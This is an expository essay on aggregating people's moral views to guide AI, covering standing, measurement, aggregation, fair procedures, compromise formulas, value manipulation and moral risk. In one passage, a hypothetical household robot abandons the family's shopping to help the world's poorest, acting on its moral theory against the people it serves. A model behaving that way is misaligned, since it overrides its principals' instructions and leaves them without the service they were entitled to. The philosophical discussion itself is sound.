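Before combining people's views, a developer has to decide whose views to collect, and no voting rule can count the views of people who weren't asked. Choosing whom to ask looks like a moral decision, yet aggregation is appealing partly because it seems to spare designers from making such decisions.

### The case for letting people decide

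No moral theory is generally accepted, but a machine that acts for millions of people has to act anyway. If its designers build in their favourite theory, they impose it on everyone who rejects it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2004 proposed an AI that would act on the combined and idealised wishes of humanity, wrote that its programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". A fair procedure for combining people's views avoids imposing the designers' theory, and people who lose can at least see that their views counted as much as the winners'.

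Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, also quotes a practical argument from the Moral Machine researchers. They argue that ethicists' answers, even if unanimous, would be useless if the public disliked them enough to refuse driverless cars.

Some people also hope that a crowd will judge better than any one designer. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this hope fits badly with the argument from fairness. "Better" needs a standard, and using the crowd's own view would be circular, so someone has to supply the standard from outside. Robinson adds that if ethics is like physics, a vote would produce only a folk theory.

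### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum responds to the argument from fairness by saying that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to follow. The designers have to decide whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*) and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

His main example is how a driverless car should drive. Driving fast benefits the people inside, while driving efficiently benefits almost everyone else. One study he cites found that programming alone can change a car's energy efficiency by 13 per cent.

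Suppose a village must decide whether driverless cars should pass through it fast or slowly. The driving records of its 60 adults suggest that 36 favour fast and 24 favour slow. The table uses made-up numbers and changes one decision at a time.

| Decision | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Adults only, judged by driving records, one vote each | 36 | 24 |
| *Standing*: add 20 children, of whom 18 favour slow | 38 | 42 |
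| *Standing*: give a trustee for future people 20 votes, cast for less pollution | 36 | 44 |
| *Standing*: give a trustee for the local animals 20 votes, cast for fewer collisions | 36 | 44 |
| *Measurement*: ask how cars ought to be driven, and ten of the fast drivers say slowly | 26 | 34 |
| *Aggregation*: add up strength of preference, with supporters of slow caring twice as much | 36 | 48 |

Any one of these changes reverses the result, and each has arguments in its favour. Children under 15 make up about a quarter of the world's population. Elections exclude them because their judgment is immature, and Baum thinks this may do little harm when their parents can vote. Future people have less protection, since the living tend to care less about later generations than about their own. The 20 votes that the table gives their trustee are arbitrary, but if every future person had a vote, they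 could outvote the living on everything.

Animals cannot fill in questionnaires, so someone would have to interpret their behaviour or brain scans. Baum imagines robots that run livestock farms. If the robots learned their values only from the managers, they might treat the animals even more harshly than human farmhands do. If they learned from the animals too, the robots might conclude that they should set the animals free.

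Measurement is difficult even for adults who can speak for themselves. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people care about gains and losses when they come later. The estimated discount rates ran from −6 per cent to infinity, and much of the variation seems to come from differences in method. At −6 per cent a year, $100 of damage 50 years from now counts as about $2,200 today, compared with $23 at 3 per cent and nothing at an infinite rate.

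Yudkowsky hoped to avoid such inconsistencies by using the values people would hold if they knew more and had thought longer. But reflection can lead to conclusions most people would reject. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. A designer who prefers people's considered values to their ordinary ones relies on such cases being rare.

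Designers cannot leave the choice of who may vote entirely to a vote, because that vote also needs an initial electorate. Women in the United States and elsewhere, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

Baum does not think this makes aggregation uniquely bad, since a utilitarian who programs a machine directly also has to decide whether animals and future people count. He concludes that these decisions can matter more than whether the machine uses aggregation.

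### The relocation argument

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik reach a similar conclusion by separating social aggregation from two other kinds. *Value aggregation* is moral aggregation that gives each option an overall value. *Uncertainty aggregation* combines verdicts across the possible situations and moral views. For this, they extend expected choiceworthiness to cover uncertainty about the facts as well as about moral theories.

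Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A machine that chooses between options with several morally relevant features needs some way to weigh those features, and often to handle uncertainty about them.
2. Weighing them explicitly requires moral premises on which people disagree.
3. Social aggregation seems to avoid those premises by using people's own judgments.
4. But it needs decisions about who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent and weigh their views, and which procedure to use. These decisions affect the result, and only moral reasons can justify them.
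5. Social aggregation therefore moves the moral commitments elsewhere instead of removing them, and can hide them inside a learned model.

The village example supports the fourth step. Arrow's theorem does too, because a designer who cannot have every desirable property must choose which to give up. The conclusion that aggregation is not morally neutral seems right.

Baum and Slavkovik also claim that social aggregation cannot *replace* value aggregation, but this is less clear. When villagers vote for slow cars, each has already weighed safety against convenience. Someone has to weigh these values, but the voters can do it instead of the machine or its designer.

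Even aggregation rules that look like common sense can favour one moral theory over another. Baum and Slavkovik list four conditions on value aggregation that they call "minimal and widely accepted". One is that adding something morally positive always raises the overall value. A sum satisfies this condition, but an average does not: if one person has a well-being of 10 and we add another with 2, the average falls to 6. The condition therefore favours total utilitarians over average utilitarians in their long-running dispute about whether extra happy people make the world better. It also rules out judging an outcome by its worst-off member.

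Another moral decision is which matters a group should decide at all. Someone who objects to nudity may want their own phone to block it, whatever the majority thinks. Baum and Slavkovik connect this to Amartya Sen's *liberalism* condition, which gives individuals the final say on some issues. Sen proved in 1970 that this can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. His example used a novel, but a photograph works equally well. Suppose a nude photograph can appear on Olive's phone, on Victor's or on neither:

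- Olive would most like it to appear on neither. Failing that, she would rather see it herself than let Victor enjoy it.
- Victor would most like it to appear on Olive's phone, to broaden her mind. Failing that, he would like it on his own.

If Olive has the final say about her own phone, "neither" beats "Olive's". If Victor has the final say about his, "Victor's" beats "neither". But both of them prefer "Olive's" to "Victor's", so every option loses to another.

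Agreement about morality would not settle who gets to direct a machine. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (2025) imagines that everyone accepts the same moral theory and builds it into their robots. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but it does not come back because the theory requires it to help the world's poorest people instead.

### Are procedures easier to agree on?

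A defender of aggregation can accept that designers take a moral position, but reply that people can agree on a procedure more easily than on the moral questions themselves. For example, people who disagree strongly about capital punishment may still accept the result of the same election.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling argue that AI should follow principles that come from fair processes, rather than simply follow human intentions or be "helpful, honest and harmless". In their view, those standards give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and they neglect the need to justify the system's behaviour to people with different values.

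However, people also disagree about which processes are fair. Suppose two patients have claims to a single dose of a drug, and one claim is three times as strong as the other. We could give the dose to the patient with the stronger claim, toss a coin, or hold a lottery that gives that patient a 75 per cent chance. The philosopher John Broome argued for the weighted lottery. Sharadin, in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, defends him against critics who find such lotteries unacceptable. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies Broome's theory to the procedural approach to AI, and argues that a fair procedure must respect claims in proportion to their strength. But somebody must then judge how strong each claim is, and people with different values will often disagree about that.

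The procedural reply still has some force. People need to agree on a procedure only once, rather than on an answer to every case, and many who share few other values accept that each adult should have one vote. The reply is weaker for those who cannot take part. Cows and people who will be born in 2150 cannot accept a procedure, so agreement among present adults does not justify the result to them.

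### What people call a fair compromise

We can choose a formula for combining preferences by asking people which results look fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested two formulas. The *utilitarian sum* multiplies each group's utility by the group's share of the population, then adds the results. The *Nash product* raises each group's utility to the power of that share, then multiplies the results together. When the groups are the same size, we can compare plain sums and products.

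In one scenario, a health department is considering proposals that would cut the cost of a medical visit for three equal groups. Two of the three proposals were:

| Proposal | Group 1 saves | Group 2 saves | Group 3 saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the unequal proposal and the product favours the equal one. The third proposal was worse by both measures.

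Moore and colleagues asked American adults which of the three proposals was the "best compromise". Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life. The study had four versions, each with 102 participants. Three showed charts of the sum, the product or both, and the fourth showed only the numbers. In each version, participants gave 216 answers to scenarios on which the two formulas disagreed.

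| | Chose the product's answer | Chose the sum's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |
| With charts (range over three versions) | 145–165 (67–76%) | 24–38 (11–18%) |

Random guessing would give 33 per cent for each. People who saw only numbers seem to have found the task difficult. When both formulas favoured the same proposal, they chose it in 56 of 132 answers.

The main experiment cannot show that people judge proposals by anything like a product. Every saving was 1, 51 or 101. With equal groups and only these values, the formulas can pick different clear winners only when one proposal gives 51 to everyone and another gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third. Anyone who simply prefers equal shares would therefore choose the same proposal as the product formula. The word "compromise" may also encourage people to split things equally.

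Other tests in the paper are more informative. People also favoured the product when the outcomes were random numbers from 1 to 101. They preferred its recommendations to those of a rule that helps the worst-off group as much as possible, and to those of sums with a penalty for inequality.

The product also depends on where we set zero. If each group already saves $100 per visit and we count that too, the product is 101 × 201 × 201 = 4,080,501 for the unequal proposal and 151³ = 3,442,951 for the equal one, so the unequal proposal now ranks higher. Moving zero does not change how the sum ranks the proposals, but the sum requires a common unit for everyone's utility, which the product does not. A designer who adopts the popular formula must still decide what counts as zero.

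The choice of formula matters more in some settings than in others. Moore and colleagues found that the two formulas disagreed in 15 per cent of 98,694 cases from a dataset about values for and against various actions, but in only 0.7 per cent of 12,600 cases based on Moral Machine.

### Changing people's values before anyone measures them

Even if everyone accepted the same procedure, someone could change the views that go into it. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, classifies the ways of doing this, with examples such as these:

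| | When designing the system | Once it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Draw voting districts to suit one side | – |

If a machine follows the values of everyone now alive, murdering a minority would remove that group's values from the count and leave more agreement among the survivors. Baum argues that past killings already have this effect, because Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations and would make up a larger share of humanity without genocide. If AI systems' own values were ever counted, someone could win a vote by making enough copies of a program that shares their views.

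Few AI systems that combine a society's values are in use outside research, so most of these dangers are hypothetical, but they still strengthen the relocation argument. Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics, which also changes people's values but is usually good. Designers need some way to tell good influence from bad, and they cannot get it from society's aggregate values, because the influence changes those values.

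Designers also cannot rely only on good decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. If a rule gives standing to all living adults, preventing an adult from voting breaks it, but killing that adult does not, because the dead have no standing. To condemn the killing, designers need existing law or a moral theory that does not depend on a vote.

### Choosing by moral risk

Robinson asks what kind of problem moral disagreement is. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no fact to discover, and they need a compromise. Moral disagreement could be like either, so she distinguishes three kinds of response:

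- *Moral solutions* apply a theory or principle and largely ignore the details of the disagreement. The principle may be one that people already share, or one they would accept under ideal conditions.
- *Compromise solutions* use people's views to find a fair outcome, for example by voting.
- *Epistemic solutions* treat people's views as evidence of what is right. The machine might assign probabilities to moral theories, or look for the most coherent position that fits people's judgments.

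She considers moral solutions the weakest, because they either impose a disputed theory or give no answer where people disagree. The other two are harder to separate, since both can give everyone an equal say and steer a machine away from extreme choices that almost everybody rejects. If there are no moral facts, however, she thinks compromise may be the only one of the three that makes sense.

If designers ask people how to handle a moral disagreement, they must still decide how to handle disagreement about that. Suppose people disagree about whether the law should require seatbelts, and also about whether to settle this by compromise or by looking for the truth. The machine could treat their views on the second question as evidence, conclude that compromise is best, and then hold a vote on seatbelts. But its designers would already have chosen to settle the second question by looking for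 the truth, without asking anyone.

Robinson proposes that designers make these unavoidable choices by minimising *moral risk*, which depends on how likely a choice is to be morally wrong and how much would be lost if it were. A vote based on good information about people's views may be safer than a search for moral truth based on bad evidence, though in other cases the reverse can be true.

People who disagree about morality will also disagree about what would be lost. Someone who thinks animals matter will see leaving them out as an enormous risk, while someone who does not will worry more about giving them votes. Moral risk is more useful for ruling out designs that are bad on almost any view, such as Robinson's example of a system that works out what people want from healthcare by looking at their Amazon purchases.
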